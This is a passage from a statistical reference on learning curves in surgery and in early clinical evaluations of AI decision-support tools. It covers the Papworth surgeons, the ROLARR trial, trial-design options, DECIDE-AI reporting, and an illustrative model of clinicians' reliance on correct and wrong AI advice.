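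For surgeon 3, the estimates were β = −3.998, γ = −0.120 and τ = 21. At case 1, the exponent is 0.120 × (1 − 21) = −2.4, and exp(−2.4) is 0.091. The logit is therefore −3.998 × 0.091 = −0.36, which corresponds to a risk of 41%. The same calculation for other cases gives these risks for a patient of average age:

| Case | Logit | Risk of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | 41% |
| 6 | −0.66 | 34% |
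| 11 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 16 | −2.19 | 10% |
| 21 onwards | −4.00 | 1.8% |

The paper states that γ must be positive but reports a negative estimate. Only the negative value makes sense, because with β at −3.998 and γ at +0.120, the risk would be practically zero at case 1 and rise to 1.8% by case 21. The requirement probably comes from the simpler exponential curve, where a positive γ gives a falling risk.

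The fitted curve also has an unusual shape for a learning curve. Improvement normally slows with practice, but here the risk falls by 18 points between cases 1 and 11 and by 21 points between cases 11 and 21, then stops falling. The formula partly explains this, because it makes the logit change ever faster until case τ.

The estimates rest on very few deaths. The curve implies about five among surgeon 3's first 20 patients and two or three among the other 127. So few deaths are hardly enough to estimate τ, the end of learning, to within one operation, yet its 95% confidence interval runs only from 20.1 to 21.9. That interval was calculated on the assumption that the curve has the right shape. The interval for γ, from −0.241 to 0.001, just includes zero, a value at which the model has no learning.

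The statistical support for the two-phase model was also weak. For surgeon 3, its BIC of 69.5 was worse than the logarithmic curve's 67.7. It was about one point better than the exponential curve's, but differences of less than two points are usually considered negligible. Papachristofi and colleagues call the support weak but prefer the two-phase model because it also estimates how long learning lasts, which could help trial organisers decide when surgeons are ready to take part. This makes the model useful if learning has an end point, but doesn't show that it has one.

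### Surgeon 2's harder patients

For surgeon 2, the estimate of τ depended on its starting value. The software that fits this kind of model starts from a guess for each parameter and improves it step by step. When the researchers started τ between 200 and 220, the estimate hardly moved, but from lower values, such as 50, it settled at 125 and the fit was better. They also fixed τ at each possible value in turn and fitted the rest of the model, and the fit was best with τ at about 140.

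The confusion seems to come from a change in the patients. Surgeon 3 joined when surgeon 2 had done about 200 operations. From then on, surgeon 2 took the higher-risk patients and chose easier ones for surgeon 3's training. Surgeon 2's results got worse at about this point, and the model could not separate the effect of higher-risk patients from a loss of skill. The researchers settled on 125 operations as the end of learning and attributed later changes in results to the patients.

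The effect of age shows how much patient selection can matter. In the model for surgeon 3, each extra year of age raised the odds of death by about 10%. At the plateau, a patient of average age had a 1.8% risk of death, and one ten years older had a 4.5% risk. A surgeon who began to operate on patients ten years older could therefore appear to have become much less skilled. Surgeons also consider other factors when they choose patients, but age was the only such factor in the model.

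Patient selection makes it unsafe to conclude that surgeon 3 learned six times as fast as surgeon 2. A more experienced colleague had chosen and supervised more than 50 of surgeon 3's cases, compared with seven of surgeon 2's. Surgeon 3's estimated plateau began at case 21, when the colleague was still choosing the patients and helping in the operating theatre. But selection explains the early plateau better than it explains the steep fall before it. About five of the first 20 patients died, which is surprisingly many if they were easy cases. Chance may have made the early results worse than surgeon 3's ability at the time, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

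### Surgeon 1's four-year break

Surgeon 1 started the programme but later stopped doing the operation for four years. Results improved before the break, were worse after it, and then improved again. The two-phase model allows for only one period of learning, and fitting it gave two competing values of τ, one for before the break and one for after. Neither stretch was long enough for surgeon 1 to reach a plateau. Papachristofi and colleagues suggest a model with two learning phases and a plateau, but they had too few data to fit one.

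A count of past operations is therefore an incomplete measure of experience, because it treats an operation last week the same as one five years ago. *Learning curve for open surgical repair of acute type A aortic dissection* provides some further evidence that gaps matter. The study followed 17 junior surgeons who repaired tears in the body's main artery. Those who took longer to reach 25 operations tended to have higher patient death rates (correlation 0.61). But surgeons who operate rarely may also work in hospitals where the whole team has less practice, so the delay may not have caused the higher death rates.

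Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues propose a method that may cope better with interruptions. It gives more weight to recent operations and estimates the probability that a trainee's results are now close enough to an agreed standard. If each operation counts for 5% less than the next one, an operation loses half its weight after about 14 more. The method does not require learning to end at a fixed point, so it could follow decline as well as improvement. But its weights depend on the number of operations since, not the time elapsed, so a surgeon returning from four years away would start with an outdated estimate. The researchers also developed it for operating times, and it would need changes to handle deaths.

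### The surgeon or the hospital

The later a surgeon joined, the faster they appeared to learn. Surgeon 1, who had no experienced colleague at the hospital, never reached a stable level. Surgeon 2 took about 125 operations to reach one, and surgeon 3 about 21. Supervision and easier patients may account for part of this pattern, but over the same years the hospital's staff also gained experience in choosing patients, giving anaesthetics and treating complications. Papachristofi, Klein and Sharples (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of multiple providers in complex surgical interventions*, make the general point that surgical results depend on the whole team and the patients as well as on the lead surgeon.

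In *Pulmonary thromboendarterectomy*, Jenkins, Tsui and colleagues (2022) later reviewed 2,116 of these operations, performed at Papworth up to September 2019. They divided the operations chronologically into four groups of 529. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.3% in the first group to 4.0%, 3.4% and 1.9% in the next three. They suggest that the hospital as a whole may have needed up to 500 operations to learn, and credit both better choice of patients and better surgery for the fall in deaths. New treatments had also appeared by the later years, including drugs for patients whom surgeons could not help.

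Most of the 727 operations in the earlier study fall in that first group, when the hospital was still improving. A surgeon whose skill never changed could have shown a falling death rate over those years because the rest of the team got better. Jenkins and colleagues also cite the earlier study as evidence that each surgeon in the programme needed about 125 operations, but that figure was the estimate for surgeon 2 alone.

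In principle, researchers could separate the two kinds of learning by recording both the surgeon's own case number and the hospital's. Surgeon 3's tenth operation came after the hospital had done several hundred, while surgeon 1's tenth was among the hospital's first. If enough surgeons had joined at different times, a model could estimate the effect of each count while adjusting for how ill the patients were. It could not do so reliably with only three surgeons who differed in how much supervision they had and in their mix of patients.

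## Allowing for surgeons' learning in randomised trials

The surgeons at Papworth had no other operation to compare with pulmonary endarterectomy, so their learning curves could not show whether a different technique would have been better. Surgical trials often compare a new technique with an established one. If the surgeons are still learning the new technique, the result depends partly on when the trial takes place and who operates.

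### Too early or too late

A trial that begins soon after a new operation is introduced compares surgeons' first attempts at it with an operation they have done for years. Cook (2009), in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, describes a randomised trial in which D2, a newer form of stomach cancer surgery, led to more complications than the alternative. Critics argued that the surgeons were still learning D2 during the trial.

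Delaying a trial carries a different risk, because surgeons are willing to randomise patients only while they are unsure which operation is better, a state called equipoise. Ramsay and colleagues cite "Buxton's law", which holds that it is always too early to evaluate a technique rigorously until suddenly it is too late. By the time researchers ran trials of keyhole gallbladder removal, much of the profession was already convinced that it worked.

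Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, say the accepted time for a trial is after the technique has stopped changing and before most surgeons have adopted it. But a large trial needs many surgeons, and organisers can usually find enough only once the technique has begun to spread. Many of those surgeons will be new to it, so even a well-timed trial is likely to include learners.

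Some researchers have argued for randomising from the first patient, so that everyone has a fair chance of getting the better treatment. The usual objection is that the result will be out of date once the technique has changed. A "tracker trial" would start early and record each change as it happened, but according to Cook's review, nobody had run a complete one by 2009.

### A better operation with worse average results

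Suppose ten surgeons in a trial each perform 60 operations with a new technique and 60 with the old one. The old technique's complication rate stays at 10%, while the new technique's rate starts at 20% and falls to 6%.

| Each surgeon's operations | Complications, new technique | Complications, old technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 21–40 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
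| 41–60 | 12 of 200 (6%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Whole trial | 76 of 600 (12.7%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The new technique is 2.7 percentage points worse on average but 4 points better at the plateau. If the same surgeons had each done 120 operations of each kind, the new technique's average would have been 9.3%, and the trial would have favoured it.

These two effects are different estimands (the exact quantities a study is designed to estimate). A patient whose surgeon has done several hundred of the new operations needs to know the effect at the plateau. A hospital whose surgeons would be starting from scratch also has to count the complications that occur while they learn. After 60 new operations, each surgeon in the example has had 1.6 more complications than the old technique would have caused. Each later operation prevents 0.04 complications, so the excess is offset by the hundredth. Reaching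 that point would take six months at 200 operations a year and ten years at ten a year.

The average also depends on the mix of experience among the surgeons in the trial. Surgeons keep learning after the trial ends, so the average may no longer apply by the time hospitals read the results. The same is true of decision support if its effect changes as clinicians gain experience with it.

### A curve for each surgeon

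Instead of averaging over surgeons' experience, a statistician can include it in the analysis. In 2004, Cook, Ramsay and Fayers proposed doing this with a hierarchical model, in which patients are grouped within surgeons. A simple version for patient *i* of surgeon *j* is:

*y*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + *T*ᵢⱼ(δⱼ + βⱼ log *x*ᵢⱼ) + *e*ᵢⱼ

- *y* is the outcome, such as operating time.
- *T* is 1 for the new technique and 0 for the old one.
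- *x* is the surgeon's case number with the new technique.
- α is the surgeon's usual result with the old technique.
- δ is the difference between the techniques at the surgeon's first new operation, where log *x* is zero.
- β is the rate at which that difference changes with experience.
- *e* is the variation between patients that the rest of the model does not explain.

The treatment effect therefore varies by surgeon and case, and equals δⱼ + βⱼ log *x* for surgeon *j* at case *x*. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the model predicts the logit of the risk instead.

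Most surgeons in a trial do too few operations for their results alone to give a reliable curve. The model therefore assumes that their values of α, δ and β are scattered around a common average, and it estimates the average and the amount of scatter together. The fewer cases a surgeon has, the more their estimated curve is pulled away from their own results and towards the average.

The strength of this pull depends on how much surgeons differ. Ramsay and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the operating times of 702 keyhole hernia repairs by 27 surgeons. The variance in log operating time was 0.047 between surgeons and 0.110 between patients of the same surgeon. The weight on a surgeon's own average is then 0.047/(0.047 + 0.110/*n*), where *n* is the number of operations. This gives a weight of 30% after one operation, 68% after five and 90% after twenty. Complications depended much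 less on who operated, so the weight after five operations would be only about a third.

Of the 702 repairs, 421 were part of a randomised trial, and the surgeons did the rest outside it during the same period. One surgeon did 18 repairs in the trial and 67 outside it. When Ramsay's team counted every repair, the predicted operating time fell from 70 minutes for the first repair to 49 for the two-hundredth. It appeared to fall to 44 when they left out the repairs done outside the trial. The confidence intervals for the two learning rates overlapped, but trial organisers still need to ask surgeons about all their operations.

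Even the full count left out the repairs surgeons did before joining the trial, and each surgeon was supposed to have done at least ten by then. The team analysed only the keyhole operations, so their model describes learning but does not compare treatments. Cook reports that researchers have also used a hierarchical model in a large trial of stitching materials and techniques for perineal repair.

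### ROLARR with and without adjustment

*Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) compared treatments with and without adjusting for surgeons' learning. ROLARR was an international trial that randomised 471 patients with rectal cancer to robot-assisted or standard keyhole surgery. Each surgeon performed both. The main outcome was conversion to open surgery during the operation.

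Surgeons converted 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1%) and 28 of 230 standard ones (12.2%). The main analysis, which did not account for surgeons' experience, gave an odds ratio of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), so it did not show a clear benefit from the robot.

About every three months, surgeons had reported how many operations of each kind they had done, inside and outside the trial. The researchers added these counts to the model. Experience with standard keyhole surgery made little difference, but experience with the robot did:

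| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion, robotic against standard | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

For a surgeon with the mean experience of 68 robotic operations, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.40 (0.17 to 0.95), whereas the unadjusted odds ratio was 0.61 and compatible with no effect. The two differ mainly because 0.40 describes a more experienced surgeon than most patients had. A few very experienced surgeons had raised the mean, and about half of the patients had a surgeon with fewer than 50 robotic operations. For a surgeon with 50, the adjusted estimate is close to the unadjusted one and still compatible with no effect.

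The evidence for learning is also fairly weak. There were only 47 conversions, and the confidence interval for the effect of robotic experience barely excluded no effect. The researchers chose the best-fitting of eight curve shapes, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is. But they found a very similar pattern when they left out the most experienced surgeons' patients.

The trial also did not randomise experience, so surgeons who had done 100 robotic operations may have been more talented than those who had done 30, or worked with better teams. The researchers tried to let each surgeon learn at a different rate, but the model did not converge. They therefore assumed that every surgeon had the same learning curve, but allowed overall conversion rates to differ between surgeons.

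Learning can bias a comparison even when every surgeon treats both groups. The cleft palate trial randomised babies before they were 6 months old to surgery at 6 or 12 months of age, so each surgeon's earlier operations were mostly on the younger group. Without adjustment, surgery at 6 months appeared to take 7.1 minutes longer. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* put the difference at 4.4 minutes after allowing for the order of operations and surgeons' previous experience with the technique. The adjustment hardly changed the comparison of fistula rates.

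### A minimum number of cases

Organisers can also try to make sure that surgeons have finished learning before they join a trial. *Managing clustering effects and learning effects in the design and analysis*, a review of guidance used in the UK, found twice as many documents on designing such trials as on analysing them.

The simplest rule is to require surgeons to have done a minimum number of operations before they join the trial. ROLARR required 30 keyhole rectal cancer operations, including at least 10 with the robot and 10 without. The organisers had little evidence about how long robotic surgery takes to learn, and a higher minimum would have left them with fewer surgeons. If the adjusted analysis is right, at least some of the surgeons who met the requirement were still learning.

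Better evidence does not necessarily establish how many cases to require of surgeons. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites one study that put proficiency in standard keyhole rectal surgery at 50 cases and another in which operating times did not fall significantly until 90 cases. Papachristofi and colleagues point out that surgeons learn at different rates, so no quota guarantees that all of them have finished learning.

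### A required standard

A trial can instead require surgeons to show that they operate well enough. Cook describes a hernia trial that combined this rule with a minimum number of operations. Surgeons had to complete ten keyhole repairs and then demonstrate competence in five more under supervision.

The organisers of the cleft palate trial thought a quota of operations was unrealistic because many of the surgeons could not have done enough to meet it. The surgeon who had developed the technique taught it to them in the operating theatre and had to endorse each of them as competent. The two surgeons who were new to the technique still got faster during the trial, but their steady fistula rate suggests they may have been safe from the start.

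A supervisor's opinion is subjective, but a statistical standard has problems too. Papachristofi and colleagues suggest that a cautious organiser could admit only surgeons whose 95% confidence interval at the plateau includes the required level. They warn that this can fail when the estimates are imprecise. The rule can favour surgeons with shorter records, because their intervals are wider. For example, if the required complication rate is 10%, a surgeon with 4 complications in 20 operations would pass, with an interval of about 6% to 44%. A surgeon with 40 in 200 has the same 20% rate but would fail, with an interval of about 15% to 26%.

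If a standard does select experts, the trial's results apply only to experts. In the invented trial, admitting only surgeons who had already done 40 of the new operations would give complication rates of 6% and 10%. A hospital that adopted the technique because of these results could expect a 12.7% rate over each surgeon's first 60 cases. Papachristofi and colleagues add that surgeons who take up a technique early may learn faster and end up better than those who take it up later.

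### Leaving out the first cases

In a trial with an induction period, surgeons join before they have finished learning, but the main analysis leaves out their first cases. The first month of the Kenyan rollout of AI Consult was similarly analysed separately.

The organisers must decide how long the period should last and whether to measure it in weeks or cases. Bouché and colleagues found that orthopaedic researchers who compared early and late cases either chose the dividing point arbitrarily or split the series into equal parts.

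Counting patients across a whole trial can give a misleading picture of each operator's experience. *Balloon pressure monitoring for radial artery hemostasis after transradial coronary procedures*, a 2026 trial protocol, concerns a new way to stop bleeding from the wrist after heart procedures. The researchers plan to compare the first 50 patients treated with the new system with all later ones, because pilot data suggested that operators become proficient after about 50 procedures. But those 50 patients are shared among all the operators. If five operators treated equal numbers, each would have treated only ten by the cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that this mixes operators at different stages of learning, and plan to repeat the comparison with only the two busiest.

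Excluding early patients only from the new technique's group would also undo the balance that randomisation created, so the analysis has to exclude the corresponding patients from the other group too. Even then, the results omit complications from the induction period, which a hospital needs to know about when deciding whether to adopt the technique.

### Surgeons who perform only one technique

In an expertise-based trial, researchers randomise each patient to a surgeon who specialises in one of the two techniques. Surgeons do not have to perform an unfamiliar operation or one they think inferior, which can make them more willing to take part. Trials that compare surgery with drugs often work similarly, because different specialists provide the two treatments.

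The drawback is that the technique and the surgeon change together. If the surgeons who use the robot are more skilled in general, their better results will look like an effect of the robot. In a trial like ROLARR, a skilled surgeon improves the results of both groups. Cook adds that hospitals with experts in only one technique can introduce a further bias, since they may differ in their patients or aftercare.

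Differences between surgeons also make an expertise-based trial less precise. In the hernia data, they accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in complications among trial patients. If each surgeon treated 20 patients, the trial would need about twice as many patients (1 + 19 × 0.054 ≈ 2.03) as it would if all surgeons were equally good. When every surgeon performs both operations, most of those differences cancel out.

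Organisers still have to decide who counts as an expert, so they need a quota or a standard. The trial also compares two groups of specialists, so it does not show what would happen to the patients of a surgeon who gave up the old technique to learn the new one.

### Predicting the plateau

If surgeons are still improving when a trial ends, researchers can estimate the effect at the plateau only by extending a fitted curve. At Papworth, two curves that fitted about equally well implied very different final death rates.

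The curve in ROLARR has no plateau. Each doubling of a surgeon's robotic experience roughly halves the odds ratio for conversion. The ratio would be about 0.14 at 183 operations, the highest number in the trial, and 0.02 at 1,000, which would mean that using the robot almost eliminated conversions. The formula may reasonably summarise results for surgeons with 30 to 100 operations, but it can't reliably predict what experts will eventually achieve.

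Surgeons can also reach a plateau long after a trial ends. Cook cites a study of more than 7,000 men who had their prostate removed because of cancer. Recurrence rates kept falling even after surgeons had done many operations.

Long series can also show improvement without learning, because the surgeons who stay may be better than those who leave. Suppose half of a group always have a 10% complication rate and the other half always have 20%. If all of them do 50 operations and only the better half continue, the group's rate falls from 15% to 10% even though no surgeon's rate has changed. *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* includes a check for this in the prostate research, which restricts the analysis to surgeons who had completed at least 100 operations.

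When researchers have too little data to fit a learning curve, they can ask surgeons about their learning. Cook, Ramsay and colleagues (2012) surveyed surgeons in a trial of two procedures about their experience and how they thought proficiency develops, in *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons’ Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial*. Such answers could provide a starting assumption for a model, but surgeons may misjudge their own progress.

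### Designing for every level of experience

Corrigan and colleagues (2023) argue that trials should estimate the treatment effect at each level of experience, not just one average. A hospital could then reserve a technique for experienced surgeons or supervise the others more closely. In the invented trial, the new technique would be 10 points worse in a surgeon's first 20 cases, 2 points worse in the next 20 and 4 points better after that. Unlike the average, these figures would not change with the mix of surgeons.

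In most trials, this kind of analysis is an afterthought, with too few patients to give a precise answer. Conroy (2022), in *Learning and clustering*, reviewed 247 published surgical trials and found that they under-reported how they dealt with learning. Corrigan (2023), in *Trial design and analysis methods to incorporate the complexities of surgery*, proposes building the analysis into the trial's design. Researchers would divide each surgeon's cases into bands of experience and randomise patients separately within each band. They would also recruit surgeons to cover a wide range of experience. In the scenarios Corrigan examined, the best version of this design estimated the effect at each level of experience much more precisely than a standard trial.

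Patients would still not be randomised to a level of experience, and experienced surgeons may take on harder cases. The results could therefore show which technique works better for the patients whom surgeons at a given level of experience treat, but not what would happen if a particular patient went to a more experienced surgeon.

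## Measuring learning in the first live studies of clinical AI

The organisers of a surgical trial need some idea of how long surgeons take to learn a technique before they can set a minimum number of cases or an induction period. For a decision support tool, an early live evaluation is the first chance to measure how long clinicians take to learn it, because nobody has used the tool on real patients before. Few of these studies measure learning. Those that do have mostly plotted how well or how quickly people work while using the AI, and users can improve at that without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

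### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

DECIDE-AI, a guideline from May 2022, lists what researchers should report from an early live evaluation of an AI tool. An international panel of experts agreed on 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Several parts of it concern learning and reliance:

- **Training (item 3c):** what the researchers did to familiarise users with the tool, including any training before the study.
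- **Exposure (10a):** how much exposure users had, how many times they used the tool, and whether they used it as intended.
- **Modifications (11):** any changes to the tool during the study, with their timing, the reasons for them and any change in results afterwards.
- **Agreement (12):** how far users agreed with the tool, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether they changed their minds because of it.
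- **Learning curves (14b):** the evaluation of users' learning curves.

The guideline covers the reporting of a study, not its conduct, so researchers can satisfy the last item by saying that they did not evaluate learning and explaining why. It does not specify an outcome to plot or a minimum number of cases. Item 12 also does not require researchers to count agreement with correct and wrong advice separately. A study could therefore report how often users agreed with the tool, and why they sometimes disagreed, without showing how often they followed wrong advice.

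The panel also considered an item on users' trust. Its members recognised that trust changes as users gain experience, and that knowing how it changes would help organisers decide when to start collecting data in a comparative trial. They left the item out because there was no generally accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI.

Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, checked 19 studies against the guideline. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items and 30% of the AI-specific ones. None reported users' training, exposure or learning curves. But nine of the 19 were published before the guideline. The reviewers also treated patients' informed consent as the sign of a live evaluation, which let in studies such as a comparison of algorithms on eye scans. Any study in which no clinician used the tool had no clinician learning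 to measure.

Reporting was also poor in the six studies covered by *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025), a review limited to tools that had been compared with usual care. The studies met a median of 3.5 of the guideline's 17 AI-specific items, and at least three were older than the guideline. Two assessed agreement between users and the tool. Only one described its users, who included people making decisions on a patient's behalf. In another study, only a quarter of the intensive care physicians said they used the tool regularly, so many may have had little exposure to it however long the study ran.

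### Five days with DR. INFO

In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) looked for change over time. DR. INFO is an AI assistant that searches the medical literature and answers clinicians' questions with references. In October 2025, 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal each used it for five working days. In a daily diary, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it had saved them time and improved their decisions. The company that makes DR. INFO employed all the researchers.

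| Day | Diary entries | Average rating, time saved | Average rating, decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4.26 | 4.07 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.10 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 17 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 14 | 4.36 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.33 | 4.25 |

Among the ten people who filled in the diary on all five days, a test for any difference between the days gave p = 0.657 for time saved and p = 0.463 for decision support. The ratings are compatible with no change, but with so few people they are also compatible with considerable change. Even a simple comparison of the first and last day would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change were about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. If that standard deviation were 0.8 points, the average would have to change by about 0.8, but an average that starts near 4.26 on a scale ending at 5 can rise by only about 0.74.

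People who lost interest may also have stopped writing. Suppose the 12 people who wrote on day 5 had given an average rating of 4.50 for time saved on day 1, and the other 15 had given 4.07. The day 1 average for the whole group would be 4.26, as observed. Those 12 people's average would then have fallen by 0.17 points to 4.33 on day 5, even though the published average rose. The ratings for time saved also became less varied, with the standard deviation falling from 1.02 on day 1 to 0.65 on day 5, which would be expected if the least satisfied people had dropped out. Testing only the ten who completed every day avoids comparing different groups, but it leaves out anyone who gave up.

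More seriously, the diary did not measure reliance. Nobody checked whether DR. INFO's answers were correct or recorded whether the physicians followed them. A physician who looked up every reference on Monday and none on Friday might well report saving more time on Friday. Almost all the participants who described their habits also used other decision support tools several times a week or more, so they may already have learned much of how to use such tools in general.

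Corga da Silva and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the study a feasibility pilot and say that the steady ratings do not rule out a novelty effect over a longer period.

### Learning curves of people using AI

Some researchers have plotted performance against the number of cases. Most of these studies involve beginners learning a manual skill with AI support, so they resemble studies of surgery more than studies of sepsis alerts.

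Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, 2026) taught trainee anaesthetists to find a nerve behind the knee. About half of them used software that coloured the nerve on the screen. Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues (*Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, 2023) followed trainees who performed colonoscopies with and without polyp-detection software. Wright, Soh and colleagues (*Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, 2026) studied nurses, health workers and doctors in rural Australia who used software that guides the position of a heart ultrasound probe. Huang, Koh and colleagues (*Point-of-care AI-enhanced novice echocardiography*, 2024) followed one beginner.

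| Task | Users | Cases per user | Outcome | Estimated plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve ultrasound | 10 with AI, 11 without | 15 | Clear image with every structure identified | From attempt 12 with AI, 18 without |
| Colonoscopy | 6 | About 19 with AI, 20 without | Missing more than one adenoma | None |
| Heart ultrasound, rural Australia | 10 | 18 on average | Usable images from both main positions | None |
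| Heart ultrasound, one beginner | 1 | 100 | Time to capture the images | From scan 40–60 |

The nerve ultrasound result is very weak evidence that AI shortens learning by a third. Wang and colleagues used a CUSUM chart with a target failure rate of 2% and fitted a smooth curve to each group's running total. They took the end of learning as the point where the fitted curve stops falling and starts to rise. On such a chart, a rising line means that the failure rate is above the target, so read literally, this is the point where performance starts to get worse. The figure of 18 scans is also higher than the number anyone performed, which was at most 15.

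The peak of the curve, where the failure rate first falls to the target, is a more natural landmark. Based on the published equations, the peak is at about attempt 8 with AI and between attempts 9 and 10 without it. Even that difference depends on very few failures. After the first five scans, the published success rates imply three failures in 100 scans with AI and five in 110 without it. Both groups succeeded in 98% of their last five scans, and the trainees without AI were slightly faster by then.

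In the colonoscopy study, trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it. Their CUSUM charts showed fewer bad examinations with AI throughout. Without AI, missed adenomas tended to increase after about ten cases, whereas a learning curve would normally show a decrease. The same trainees were also using AI on other patients, so they might have searched less carefully without it, a concern Budzyń and colleagues raised in Poland. With six trainees and about 20 unaided cases each, chance is at least as good an explanation.

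How long a task takes can show that users are getting used to a tool. In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices*, 30 operators made 300 ultrasound scans of the kind used after injuries. Those with AI guidance produced acceptable images more often (84% compared with 68%) but took about 14 seconds longer, with most of the delay in the first few rounds. A trial that ended after those rounds would have overstated how much the AI slows people down.

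None of these studies shows how users' response to wrong advice changed. In the nerve ultrasound study, the trainees probably saw few errors, because the software had identified the structures in this part of the leg with up to 99% accuracy in earlier work. The trainees were also never tested with the software off.

### Case order, separate curves and difficulty

The surgical methods partly apply to clinical AI. Software can log the order of cases automatically, whereas surgical researchers often had to reconstruct it. Researchers still need to ask about experience outside the study, as in ROLARR, the trial of robotic surgery. They also have to decide what to count as experience, because a radiologist who has seen 1,000 correct suggestions and three wrong ones has used the tool a lot but has little experience with its errors.

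The Australian study shows why each user needs a separate curve. When Wright and colleagues pooled all 181 scans, the odds of a complete set of usable images were almost three times as high from a user's eleventh scan onwards as in their first ten (odds ratio 2.86, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 5.56). But two of the ten users were physicians, and they did 110 of the scans. When the model included a different starting level for each user, the number of scans no longer predicted better images (odds ratio 0.71, 0.48 to 1.06). The apparent learning may have arisen because better users did more of the later scans.

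Wright and colleagues call their second model exploratory because experience and being a physician were too closely linked to separate reliably. Its results still undermine their conclusion that there was a learning curve, though they do not prove that there was no learning.

Even users with similar training can learn at different speeds. In *Nurses’ learning curves for ultrasound assessment of gastric content*, eight nurses learned to judge without AI whether a patient's stomach was empty, and needed between 16 and 29 scans to reach a 90% success rate. An induction period set at the median of 23 scans would have ended too soon for half of them.

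A similar problem arises when researchers count cases for a whole team. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* describes four newly trained sonographers whose average examination time fell from 11.0 to 8.3 minutes after about 400 cases. The published totals imply fewer than 1,000 scans, so the four probably shared the 400 cases, about 100 each.

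Studies also need to adjust for case difficulty, which is harder for AI than for surgery. Yamaguchi's team did this well by having an expert re-examine each section of the bowel straight after the trainee, which showed roughly how many adenomas there had been to find. But with decision support, cases can be hard for the clinician, the AI, or both. In the eardrum experiment, the photographs with wrong advice were harder even for unaided doctors. If a tool's errors also fall mainly on difficult cases, a change in the mix of patients could look like a change in reliance.

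### Where reliance differs from surgical skill

Models of surgical learning curves usually assume that performance improves and then levels off, but reliance can change direction. A clinician may trust a tool more each week until it makes a memorable mistake, then check everything for a month before relaxing again. If the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow goes from 30% to 60% and back to 30%, a fitted curve that can only rise or only fall may be nearly flat. Researchers who expect such reversals should use a more flexible curve and plot the raw data for each user.

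A software update can also make part of a user's experience obsolete. Suppose radiologists have learned that a tool overlooks small tumours, and the next version finds those but raises false alarms around old scars. Their habits are then suited to errors the tool no longer makes. Surgical techniques change too, but surgeons usually make the changes themselves, so they know what is different. Researchers should therefore record both a user's total number of cases and the number since the last update. In the Kenyan rollout, Penda rewrote AI Consult's instructions just as clinicians were getting used to the tool. Researchers who counted only total cases would have attributed any improvement to practice.

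Unlike a surgeon's death rate, which is always better when lower, the rate at which users follow advice is good or bad depending on whether the advice is right. A plateau in that rate is therefore not evidence of competence. For example, users who accept 95% of correct advice and 90% of wrong advice month after month are consistently over-relying on it.

In radiotherapy, researchers could easily mistake growing reliance on AI for success. AI software outlines a patient's organs on a scan, and staff correct the outlines before treatment. The size of the corrections is a direct measure of reliance, and hospitals save it for every patient. *Deep learning-enhanced image registration* compares the software's outlines with the approved ones in 275 men treated for prostate cancer. If staff stopped checking carefully, the two sets of outlines would match more closely and the software would appear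 to have improved. A fair test needs some outlines from experts who have not seen the software's version.

Uneven use also makes learning hard to measure. *Retrospective Validation and Clinical Implementation of Automated Contouring of Organs at Risk* reports that 22 radiation oncologists used the contouring software for 166 patients. The seven heaviest users accounted for 80% of its use, which left the other 15 with about two patients each, too few to fit a learning curve.

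### A model with one curve for correct advice and one for wrong

The following model is an illustration devised for this reference, not a published method. It borrows the exponential curve from surgery but applies it to the probability that a user follows the tool's advice:

logit *P*(follow) = *u* + *a* + *b* exp(−*g* × *n*)

- *u* is the user's general tendency to follow advice, compared with the average user.
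- *n* is the number of earlier cases in which the user had the tool.
- *a* is the level at which following settles.
- *b* is the difference between the starting level and the final one. A negative *b* means that following increases.
- *g* is the speed of the change.

The table shows an invented average user, for whom *u* is zero. For correct advice, *a* = 2.94, *b* = −2.54 and *g* = 0.05. For wrong advice, *a* = 0.85, *b* = −1.69 and *g* = 0.02. The last column assumes that 10% of the advice is wrong.

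| Earlier cases | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Follows any advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 43% | 84% |
| 50 | 94% | 56% | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 65% | 92% |
| 200 | 95% | 69% | 92% |

After 50 cases, this user's acceptance of wrong advice continues to rise, from 56% to 69%. The overall rate of following advice rises by only two more points, because nine-tenths of the advice is correct. Judging by the overall rate alone, the user seems to have settled down, and an organiser might reasonably end the induction period at 50 cases.

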